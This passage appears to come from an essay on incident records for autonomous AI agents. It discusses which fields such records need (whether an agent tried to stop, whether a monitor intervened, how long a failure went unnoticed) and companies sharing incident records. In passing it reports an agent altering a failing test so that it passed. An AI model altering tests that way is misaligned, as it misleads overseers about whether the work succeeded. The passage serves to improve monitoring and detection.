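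*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends fuller records, with a row for each attempted action that shows, among other things, whether the task was possible within the permitted limits, whether the agent tried to stop and whether a monitor intervened. These records would help to estimate how often agents go wrong and when. To write a constraint, an operator would also need the instruction, the action and its result. Wu would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, which an operator needs to estimate discovery probabilities.

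Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, and has built tests from incidents that other companies disclosed. A full record may expose customers' data or show attackers what works, so a company may prefer to share a reconstruction with invented names and files. Even the one-sentence report of the altered test would help an operator who had never considered that an agent might do this. The operator could search the logs for failing tests that passed after the agent changed them, and plant a few altered tests to see whether the guard blocks them.
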